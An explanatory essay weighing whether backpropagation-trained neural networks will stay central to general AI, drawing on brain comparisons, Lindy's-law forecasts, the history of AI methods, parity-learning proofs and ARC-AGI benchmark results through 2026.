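The usual evidence that the brain has a better learning rule is that it needs much less practice. Transformer compares the 50 hours of supervised driving Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads.

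That ratio exaggerates the difference in learning. Waymo's cars have driven the 200 million miles, but they may have needed far fewer to learn to drive. A 16-year-old has also spent about 80,000 waking hours watching objects move and controlling her own body before her first lesson. If that time counts as training, Waymo's 6.7 million hours on the road are only about 80 times as much. Counting the simulated miles would widen the gap again.

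Evolution also shaped the brain before birth, but the genome is too small to specify most of the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, for a total of 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. *Brains and backprop* puts the number of synapses at around 100 trillion, or about 17,000 for every bit, so experience and chance must set most of their strengths. The genome could still hold a good learning rule, a useful layout and some helpful biases. According to Transformer, babies only minutes old prefer to look at shapes arranged like a face. Karpathy's 200-line language model shows that a short set of instructions can do a great deal, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain's instructions.

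People probably learn more from each experience than today's networks do, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from the learning rule. People may also benefit from inborn structure and from choosing what to look at and try. The small experiments by Song and colleagues are some evidence that the rule matters.

The difference in energy use is weaker evidence about backpropagation. A brain runs on about 20 watts and uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. One Nvidia H100 chip running at its full 700 watts uses that much in seven months. Training on 10,000 of these chips for three months would use about 15 million kilowatt-hours, not counting the energy for cooling, which is enough for the first 20 years of over 4,000 brains.

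But the backward pass accounts for only about two thirds of the computation in training. If it used no energy, the run would still need enough energy for more than 1,000 brains. Most of the difference must come from the hardware and from the amount of data the network processes. Chips use much of their energy to move numbers between memory and processor, whereas a synapse stores its strength where it uses it. Developers can also copy a trained network as often as they like, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

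### Hinton's change of mind

In September 2017, Hinton told the news site Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). TOPBOTS, a website about AI in business, reports that he was suspicious because he didn't think the brain learns this way and because people clearly manage without so much labelled data.

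According to the report reproduced on Slashdot, Hinton thought big advances would probably need entirely new methods, while other scientists at the same conference said backpropagation still had a core role in AI's future. His point about the brain doesn't show that backpropagation is a poor method for computers. His complaint about labelled data is much weaker now, because language models learn from ordinary text.

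By 2020, Hinton was more confident about the technology. "I do believe deep learning is going to be able to do everything," he told MIT Technology Review in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*. He added that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs, citing the transformer as an example. He therefore rejected the sufficiency claim but accepted something close to the core claim.

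Hinton's larger change of view came in 2023. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left Google partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence. He now thought that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

This is compatible with the evidence that people learn from less data, because the brain is short of experience and a language model is short of weights. A person who lives to 65 has about 2 billion seconds of experience and 100 trillion synapses, or about 50,000 synapses per second. The largest network that Yin and colleagues trained had 2 billion weights, and they trained it on 15 billion tokens, or more than seven per weight. The brain has to learn as much as it can from each experience, and its learning rule may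 be better at this than backpropagation. The network has to store as much as it can in each weight, which backpropagation may do better. Developers would therefore gain most from the brain's learning rule in fields such as robotics, where experience is slow and expensive to collect.

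## What do past shifts in AI and present investment suggest?

AI researchers have already abandoned several approaches that once led the field. This history is a more direct guide to which methods engineers will keep using than evidence about the brain, which doesn't settle the question.

### Looking back as far as you look forward

In the October 2025 podcast *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy whether AI would still use something like a transformer in ten years. Karpathy said that in 2015 the field mostly used convolutional networks and nobody had invented the transformer, but researchers were already training big networks with a forward pass, a backward pass and gradient descent. He expects the networks to be much bigger by 2035 and the details to change again, but he guessed that "it's probably still a giant neural network trained with gradient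 descent."

Karpathy also thinks that general AI is about a decade away, so his forecast for 2035 is roughly a forecast about the first general AI. If general AI takes 30 years instead, the same method requires looking back 30 years, when neural networks were much less popular.

His view draws partly on an experiment with a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten ZIP codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation of the time, and Karpathy's laptop repeated it in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he made similar ones by shrinking digits from MNIST. He then added ideas from the following 33 years, one after another, and counted the mistakes on 2,007 test images:

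| Version of the network | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Rerun of the 1989 method | 82 |
| With a modern loss for choosing among ten digits | 87 |
| Also with the AdamW optimizer | 72 |
| Also with training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Also with max(0, z) units and dropout, which switches off random units during training | 32 |
| The 1989 method with 50,000 training images | 54 |
| All the modern ideas with 50,000 training images | 24 |

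The new ideas removed about 60% of the mistakes, which Karpathy rounds to half in the interview. They also made training take almost four times as long. After that he ran out of easy improvements. More data helped, and he thought most further gains would need a bigger network and more computing power.

All of the improvements kept backpropagation, which shows that 33 years of research could improve the network without replacing its learning method, at least for reading digits. But Karpathy set out to modernise a neural network, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a different kind of learner that did better.

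### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander reached a similar forecast in May 2026 from his family tree of AI methods. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that the brain is a neural network and that deep learning is a reasonable way to imitate its learning on computer hardware. He estimates when the next big change will come using Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance as large as that in about 16 years. He gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years and a 25% chance of one the size of deep learning within five.

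These figures match a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised in 1993. Suppose a technology lasts T years in total, and we happen to look at it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The technology will last at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as t/T being at most t/(t + s). A random number between 0 and 1 falls below any given value with a probability equal to that value, so

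probability of lasting at least s more years = t/(t + s)

The probability of no change is one half when s equals t, which gives Alexander's nine years for the transformer and 16 for deep learning. It is three quarters when s is a third of t, so the chance of a change is 25% within three years for the transformer and within a little over five years for deep learning.

The answer depends heavily on when the clock starts. From 2026, the rule gives:

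| Starting date | Age in 2026 | Lasts 10 more years | Lasts 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967, networks with several layers | 59 | 86% | 75% |
| 1986, the paper that made backpropagation famous | 40 | 80% | 67% |
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 62% | 44% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 47% | 31% |

If the question is whether anyone will still use networks trained by backpropagation in 2036, the rule reasonably gives 80%, because people have used them continuously since 1986. But the core claim requires them to be the main component of the best systems. They have led the field only since about 2012, and the rule gives 58% when applied from that date.

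Alexander asks when the next advance as big as deep learning will arrive, but such an advance could keep backpropagation, as the transformer did. The wait for it is therefore only a lower limit on how long backpropagation will last.

### Why the rule is weak evidence

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows a gap in Gott's argument. Across many technologies observed at random moments, half will be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't mean that a technology whose age we already know has a 50% chance of being in the first half of its life. In 1999 Caves listed 24 pet dogs and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it wouldn't live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule these were excellent bets for him, but Gott declined them. All six dogs had died by 2008, so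 Caves would have won every bet.

The rule can still hold for a known age under stronger assumptions. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, supposes that something has a constant but unknown rate k of coming to an end, and that every rate from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely. For a given k, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

average chance of surviving t years = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

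When Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt). Dividing the value for t + s years by the value for t years gives t/(t + s), the same rule as before. The technology hasn't become more durable over time, but its survival is evidence that k was low from the start.

This derivation assumes that replacement rates can be arbitrarily close to zero. If every AI method faced at least a 3% chance of replacement each year, surviving longer would eventually stop improving a method's prospects. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer who used to run MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thinks something like this is true. He argues in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026) that new technologies have eventually supplanted all earlier ones.

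The rule also assumes that we know only the age. Caves recommends it only when we can't identify any relevant timescale, and thinks that current information is usually a better guide. We wouldn't use it to predict how much longer a 12-year-old dog will live, because we know how long dogs usually live. We also know what the rivals to neural networks cost and how well they perform, and this should count for more than the age of neural networks.

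Gott's successful predictions don't add much support, because the ranges he gave were so wide. By 2016, 42 of the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared had closed, all within the range he had given with 95% confidence. That range allows something to last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For backpropagation, counted from 1986, that would be between one and 1,560 more years.

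The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this kind of forecast for a different reason. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he says he thinks Karpathy is deeply wrong to assume that the next ten years will bring about as much change as the last ten, because investment is enormous and AI is already speeding up AI research. If the next ten years bring as much change as 30 ordinary ones, we can use s = 30 in the rule, which lowers the estimate that counts from 1986 from 80% to 57%. This adjustment is rough, because faster research might mostly produce better neural networks.

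The date of general AI matters in the same way. Counting from 1986, the rule gives a 95% chance that networks trained by backpropagation will still be around if general AI arrives in two years, but only 57% if it takes 30. People who expect general AI soon have reason to be more confident that these networks will last, even if they don't trust the exact figures.

### Approaches that led and lost

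If we trace today's chatbots back to earlier methods, we find only the methods that survived. A fair test of whether AI methods last must also include those that fell out of favor, as neural networks themselves have done twice.

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine with a 400-pixel camera, one layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that a single layer of weights greatly limits the patterns such a machine can recognise. Adding layers removed these limits, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train them. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. Performance may not have been the only reason, since Olazaran (1993), a sociological history of the field, argues that public controversies shaped neural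 network research.

Symbolic methods led in the meantime. They peaked commercially with expert systems, which apply large numbers of rules written by people. The field attracted a lot of public money and many startups, and attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986. Then sales slumped, investors left, and attendance fell until about 1999. Statistical methods took over much of the work, including recognizing speech and analyzing sentences.

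Neural networks recovered at first, and in 1996 the company NCR built one from Bell Labs into its cheque-reading machines to recognise digits. But many researchers soon moved to support vector machines, the best known of the kernel methods. A support vector machine classifies a new example by measuring its similarity to selected training examples. Its training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as gradient descent on a neural network can.

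By the late 1990s, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, according to the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, although it remained common in practical uses such as detecting credit card fraud. A former student recalls in *neural nets* that neural networks almost disappeared from the proceedings of Neural Information Processing Systems, a conference named after them. Even LeCun stopped working on neural networks between 1996 and 2002, as he told the Edge AI and Vision Alliance in *The Oral History of AI*.

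Karpathy's method, applied every ten years from 1965 to 2015, would have given three or four correct forecasts out of six. In 1965 and 1975 it would have correctly predicted that symbolic methods would still lead a decade later. In 1985 it would have predicted another decade of expert systems, just before they collapsed. The 1995 forecast would have been right only if all statistical methods count as one approach. In 2005 the method would have missed the return of neural networks, and in 2015 it would have been right again. Six forecasts are too few to give a reliable percentage, but they do show that an approach can lose its lead within ten years.

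### What happened to the losers

Losing the lead did not usually mean disappearing:

| Approach | Lost its lead | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer neural networks | After 1969 | Layers of weights became the building blocks of deeper networks |
| Expert systems | Late 1980s | Companies kept the idea as "business logic", and it became central to network security |
| Multi-layer networks trained by backpropagation | Late 1990s | Fraud detection and cheque reading, then a return to the lead after 2012 |
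| Hidden Markov models for speech | 2010s | Neural networks first replaced one part of these systems, then most of the rest |
| Support vector machines | After 2012 | Still useful for small sets of data |

Neural networks could remain in use somewhere in the economy without being part of general AI. Banks may still run software that descends from expert systems, yet a language model would lose little if someone deleted any expert-system rules it contained. If neural networks followed the same path, engineers could keep using them for decades in cameras and fraud detectors while the first general AI worked without them.

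An older method can survive as a component of a newer system and still be replaced later, as hidden Markov models were in speech recognition. These models represent speech as a series of hidden states, with a probability for each transition between states. At first, neural networks only estimated which sound each state had probably produced, and the hidden Markov model still put the sounds in order. Later networks learned to do both jobs, so the hidden Markov model was no longer needed.

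The history of steam power is more encouraging for neural networks. Brooks uses it as a warning, because after transforming one industry after another for almost 200 years, steam failed to win the market for cars and was unsuitable for aircraft. But he also notes that nuclear power stations still use steam turbines to generate electricity. They depend on steam even though their source of heat is new. General AI could similarly contain a new learning method and still depend on neural networks.

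Brooks also argues that new technologies take decades of sustained work to become practical. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for over 50 years before an improvement made them efficient enough to power factories. He concludes that researchers should work on successors to neural networks now. But if he is right about the delay, a successor that nobody has started developing is unlikely to be ready for a general AI that arrives in the 2030s. The most plausible rivals are methods with a long history, such as evolutionary algorithms and program synthesis.

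### The bitter lesson

Earlier leading methods lost their position partly because they stopped improving as computers got faster. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps for a while and then holds it back. As computing gets cheaper, more general methods that can use the extra computation overtake these systems. He thought search and learning were the methods that could keep using more computation.

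Speech recognition is one of his examples. In the 1970s many language researchers thought a program would need extensive knowledge of the world to analyse sentences. To read "Fruit flies like a banana" correctly, for instance, it would need the information that fruit flies exist. A group at IBM instead estimated the probabilities of word sequences from large amounts of text, much of it legal documents from an antitrust case against the company. Communications of the ACM recounts that the group's director, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system got better every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 the system could recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

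IBM's system was a hidden Markov model, and the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on search. The bitter lesson therefore favours whichever method turns computation into ability most effectively, and for most of AI's history that method wasn't a neural network. The lesson supports backpropagation only when combined with the evidence that backpropagation produces useful gradients with very little computation. If another method used computation better, the lesson would support that method. Sutton himself is critical of language models.

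Karpathy's digit experiment also shows that built-in knowledge can help. The biggest fall in mistakes, from 72 to 43, came when he shifted the training images and trained for longer. Shifting the images builds in something people already know, that a 7 is still a 7 when it moves by a pixel. This was more useful with few examples and a tiny network than it might be in a system that learns from billions of images.

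### Are the returns still coming?

Investment alone is poor evidence that a method will last, since the expert-system boom peaked just before it collapsed. Whether investment still leads to improvement is better evidence.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise faster around 2024. Gradient-trained networks set those scores, so these networks had begun to improve faster, at least in the abilities the tests measure.

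Companies have spent enormous sums to achieve those gains. It is hard to tell whether each dollar now buys less improvement than before, because points on the index are not all worth the same. The last few points before a system can do a whole job may be worth more than all the earlier ones. Much of the spending also goes to serving customers instead of training new models.

The index combines the effects of larger scale and better ideas, so it is little evidence for or against the sufficiency claim. It is more directly relevant to persistence. As long as companies can improve their products by training bigger or better networks, they have little reason to start again with something else. If they reach general AI before the improvement stops, the component claim will be true. The expert-system companies, by contrast, lost their customers before they got close to general AI.

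### Chips, software and habit

Developers may also keep a method because their tools were designed for it. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, even if another idea would have been better in different circumstances. LeCun (2019) also wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

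The H100 chip described earlier, for example, reaches full speed only with around 300 operations per byte fetched. Neural networks can achieve this because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. A weight stored in two bytes takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which is one operation per byte. If the chip processes 300 tokens together, it can fetch the weight once and use it 300 times. A symbolic program might instead fetch one value, make one comparison, and then jump to another part of memory. If it could learn a skill with a tenth of the operations a network needs, but ran at 1% of the chip's full speed, it would take ten times as long as the network. Its inventors might then give up on the method even though it needed fewer operations.

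Software adds to backpropagation's advantage. In 1989 LeCun's team used a backpropagation simulator that he had written with a colleague. Today a researcher only has to write the forward pass, and free software works out the backward pass. Thousands of engineers can debug this kind of training, but very few have experience with large program searches. A new method has to overcome these disadvantages before anyone can compare it fairly with backpropagation.

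Present investment makes neural networks trained by backpropagation more likely to persist, but it doesn't show that they are the best way to build general AI. It also favors neural networks more than backpropagation, because the evolution strategy EGGROLL already runs efficiently on the chips used for backpropagation. If EGGROLL trained networks well enough, a company could switch to it without replacing any hardware.

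Specialised hardware has failed to keep AI methods popular before. In the 1980s companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Their market collapsed when ordinary workstations became fast enough to do the same work for less. Bell Labs designed chips for neural networks, but interest in them still faded in the late 1990s. When interest returned in 2012, neural networks ran on graphics chips that manufacturers had developed mainly for video games.

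A successor could use existing hardware in the same way, especially if it also relied on multiplying tables of numbers. If it didn't, its inventors would probably have to show a large advantage over neural networks on small problems before anyone would spend billions on new chips for it.

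## Are there things that gradient-trained networks cannot learn?

Cheap chips and mature software won't keep gradient-trained networks in use if general AI has to learn something that these networks can't. Since the 1980s, critics have suggested several things that might be beyond them. The mathematical case is clearest for parity, a problem that an ordinary program can solve in a fraction of a second.

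### Parity, where a nearly correct guess is worthless

Suppose somebody secretly picks some of the positions in a string of 30 bits. A string's label is "odd" if the bits at those positions sum to an odd number, and "even" otherwise. A learner sees strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones. There are 2³⁰, or about a billion, ways to pick the positions.

In most learning problems, a partly correct answer is better than chance. A network that has learned only about ears will still tell cats from dogs more than half the time, and gradient descent can improve it from there. Parity is an exception, because a partly correct guess at the secret subset does no better than chance. If the subset has 15 positions and a guess contains only 14 of them, the guess is right for exactly half of all strings.

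Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah worked out what this does to the gradient in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Write "odd" as −1 and "even" as +1. Let h(x) be the correct label of string x, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the rate at which that output changes with one particular weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient entry for that weight is

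average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

Only the second average depends on the secret subset. Any two different parities agree on half of the strings and disagree on the other half, so if we treat each parity as a list of 2³⁰ labels, the lists are all at right angles to each other. There are also exactly as many lists as strings. A version of Pythagoras's theorem then applies: if we square the second average for every possible subset and add up the squares, the total is the average of g(x)². Dividing by the number of subsets gives

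average squared effect of the subset = average of g(x)² / 2³⁰

So the choice of subset accounts for about a billionth of the gradient's squared size. Its typical effect on the gradient is the square root of that, about one part in 33,000. A gradient estimated from n random strings has an error of roughly 1/√n on the same scale. The learner would therefore need about a billion strings before the effect was as large as the error, and by then it could have seen nearly every possible string.

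This argument applies to any architecture, since p(x) can be any network. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) recounts that in the 2017 experiments, a layered network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits. Evolution strategies, which use loss values instead of gradients, wouldn't help either, because the loss depends on the secret subset just as weakly as the gradient does.

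An ordinary program succeeds because it doesn't need partly correct guesses to score better than wrong ones. Each labelled string gives an equation with 30 unknowns, one for each position, and about 40 strings almost always give enough equations to find the subset by elimination. But elimination fails if a tenth of the labels are wrong, and nobody knows any fast method for that case when the strings are long.

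### How a network can still match any efficient learner

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a result that seems to contradict all this. A neural network of polynomial size, trained by stochastic gradient descent, can learn any problem that some algorithm can learn from examples in polynomial time, including parity, to almost the same accuracy. Polynomial time means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

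Both results hold because they describe different training procedures. One difference is in the starting weights, which Abbe and Sandon don't choose at random. They build a network that works like a computer running the other learning algorithm, with some of its weights as memory that each training step writes to. The construction doesn't depend on which subset is right, so the answer isn't simply built into the starting weights. Their earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), points out that one could otherwise start with a network that already computes the correct parity.

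The other difference is the number of examples behind each gradient. The gradient from a single string contains a lot of information about that string, and the emulated algorithm can use it. Averaging over many strings wipes this information out and leaves only the tiny effect in the formula above. Abbe and Sandon express the limit for noisy gradient descent as

error rate ≥ ½ − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^¼

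where m is the number of examples per gradient, σ is the amount of noise in the gradients, and J is the total length of the gradients that training would produce if the labels were random. C measures how well one function from the class predicts another, and for parities on 30 bits it is 1/2³⁰. With a very large m, the last factor is about 0.0055, so unless J is large compared with σ, the error rate stays close to one half. With m = 1 the factor is about 1, and the formula no longer rules out learning.

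C is much larger if the secret subset is small. There are only 4,060 ways to pick three positions out of 30, compared with about 155 million ways to pick 15. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy gradient descent with large batches can learn parities efficiently only if the number of secret positions stays fixed as the strings get longer.

They concede that their construction may have no practical use, since anyone who can build it already has the algorithm it imitates. Real training starts from random weights and averages over large batches, so the 2017 result describes it better. But the theorem rules out a general proof that stochastic gradient descent can't learn what other methods can. Any proof of such a limit would have to restrict the starting weights, the batches or the noise.

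### Parity in small steps

A person asked for the parity of a long string would keep a running total. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows that the same idea works for a one-layer transformer. Suppose the secret positions are 3, 8, 17 and 26. The network can combine bits 3 and 8, combine bits 17 and 26, and then combine the two results. Each step involves only two values, and 30 bits form only 435 pairs, so a loss that includes the steps again falls when the network gets some of them right.

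Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient update is enough if the trainer supplies the correct intermediate results during training. They also prove that gradient-based training needs very many updates if the intermediate steps are not supervised at all. In a third version they study, the network produces the whole chain of intermediate results itself and uses extra data to check its steps.

However, someone who labels the intermediate steps has to know which bits count, which is most of the secret. This problem disappears when every bit counts. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) studies the task of deciding whether a string of a's and b's has an even number of b's. It cites a proof that a transformer can't do this in one application, but shows that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to do it step by step. A transformer trained only on an easier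 task, which amounts to checking whether the first and last letters of a string match, could also solve parity without further training. It did so by applying that check repeatedly, since updating a running parity takes the same kind of comparison at each step.

The proofs probably matter less for general AI than they seem to. People can't learn a secret 30-bit parity by intuition either, but they can solve it with algebra, and a language model can write and run a program that does the Gaussian elimination. The system as a whole would then have learned the parity from 40 examples, without using gradient descent to find it. Some problems offer no partial credit and no helpful intermediate steps, and cryptographers design them on purpose, but a general AI wouldn't have to break good encryption to do most intellectual work.

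### Recombining familiar parts

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader objection in 1988. Anybody who understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". A symbolic system gets this ability automatically, because it has a symbol for each animal and a rule for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network might learn either sentence without the other, since nothing in its design ties the two together. They accepted that a network could implement symbols and rules, but argued that the symbols would then explain its thinking and the network would only be the hardware running them. That would be a serious problem for neural networks as a theory of the mind, but not for the component claim, which allows a trained network to work in any way.

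Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the objection in 2018 by training recurrent networks to translate commands in a small language, such as "walk twice", into lists of actions. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best networks got over 99% of the rest right. In a second test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but included the other verbs in many combinations. The networks learned "walk twice" and "run twice", but the best of them got only about 1% of the new commands containing "jump" right.

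In 2023 the same researchers published a network that could do it, using a standard transformer but changing the training. Each training episode had a different invented language, and the network had to apply a few examples in the prompt to new combinations. Memorising any one language was useless, so gradient descent favoured weights that could recombine parts. On a new language of nonsense words that stood for coloured circles, people gave the right answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also passed the jump test with an error rate below 1%, but it failed on kinds of sentence structure that its training hadn't covered.

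So gradient descent can find a network that recombines parts, but as Fodor and Pylyshyn said, it doesn't do so automatically. How serious this limitation is depends on how many kinds of recombination a system has to practise. Children may need practice too, and a language model gets a huge amount from ordinary text.

### Cause and effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, said in 2018 that deep learning's achievements amounted to curve fitting. His premise is that no amount of data about what occurs together can settle what would happen if you changed something.

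In a hypothetical study of 1,000 patients, 400 of the 500 who took a drug recovered, and so did 200 of the 500 who didn't. Two explanations fit these numbers exactly. The drug may work, in which case giving it to everybody would produce 800 recoveries. Or it may do nothing, mild cases always recover, severe ones never do, and people with mild cases were more likely to take it. There would then be 600 mild cases, and giving the drug to everybody would produce 600 recoveries.

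Pearl is right that a neural network can't choose between them from this table, but neither can any other learner, such as a symbolic program or a person, because the table lacks the necessary information. This is a reason to collect different data or add assumptions, not to give up gradients. A system that can run experiments can collect the missing data.

Language models also get some causal knowledge from text, because the people who wrote the text had done experiments and had theories about causes. Pearl acknowledged this in a 2023 interview about ChatGPT. That year, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert that ran simple experiments and acted on the results. The networks never chose an experiment during training, but in new situations they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had not appeared in the training data.

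Networks may still reason poorly about causes. Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2023) gave 17 language models lists of correlations and asked whether a causal conclusion followed, and the models did little better than guessing. Those models are now old, and few of them wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. A newer test, from a critic with a different complaint, puts a system in a game with unknown rules, where it has to learn what the buttons do by pressing them.

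### Can a smooth curve invent a program?

François Chollet, who wrote the widely used neural network library Keras, has argued since at least 2017 that deep learning can't produce real abstraction. A network is a chain of smooth transformations, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs are close to those in the examples. The network should therefore do well on inputs that lie between its examples and badly elsewhere. A network trained to sort lists of up to ten numbers may fail on a list of 20, whereas a few lines of code can sort a list of any length. Small adjustments won't lead to that code, because a program with one wrong instruction may be useless.

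Chollet designed a test of this in 2019, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unknown rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising rules shouldn't help much. If Chollet was right, bigger networks would keep failing, and for years they did. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 5% of the puzzles.

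In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning, solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the contest's computing limit and 87.5% with far more computing. Chollet called it a breakthrough. He suggested that o3 was in effect using a network to guide a search for programs written in ordinary language. ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, which uses games, came out in March 2026.

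| Version | People | Early machine score | Score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 64% for an average participant in a 2024 study | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two people solved every puzzle | 24.03% (best contest entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | People solved every game | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the setup |

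Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the contest results that the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning system used open-source AI and had no internet connection, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

Size explains less of this than one might expect. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles from the first version after a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet could fairly answer that a network trained on this many ARC-style grids is still interpolating between its examples. The winners of the 2025 contest needed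 hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%.

### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game gives the player a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, but no rules and no stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level,

score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1% even though it finished the level. The person in the formula is the second best of ten first-time players, so most people would score below 100% as well. Someone who finished every level with twice as many actions would get 25%. The statement that humans solve 100% of the games and the statement that a model scored 63% are therefore on different scales.

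The early scores were still very low, with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 below 1%. The foundation studied 160 of their attempts. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often identified what an action did without working out how the whole game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one button rotated a container and another poured paint, but not that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about keys for Breakout and looked for a ball and paddle.

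Within months, newer models did far better:

| Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 0.43% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, by OpenAI's own count |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
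| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. This appears to be what Chollet said a fitted curve could not do, because the rules were new, nobody had written them down for the model, and it produced something close to a program.

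Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its score with its results on a private test of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Ning's test than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This looks like the old problem of recombination, but the evidence is one small test, and other models have since overtaken Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

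### Network, reasoning or software?

The large gaps between the two setups have led to a dispute over what accounts for the results. The software around a model, called a harness, controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

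OpenAI started the dispute in July by arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not.

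The claim to have beaten Opus 5 is doubtful in any case, because OpenAI seems to have used the easier public games, while Opus 5 earned its 30.2% on games that aren't public. OpenAI's score of 38.3% is about three times 13.3%, which was Sol's score on the public games, not three times 7.8%.

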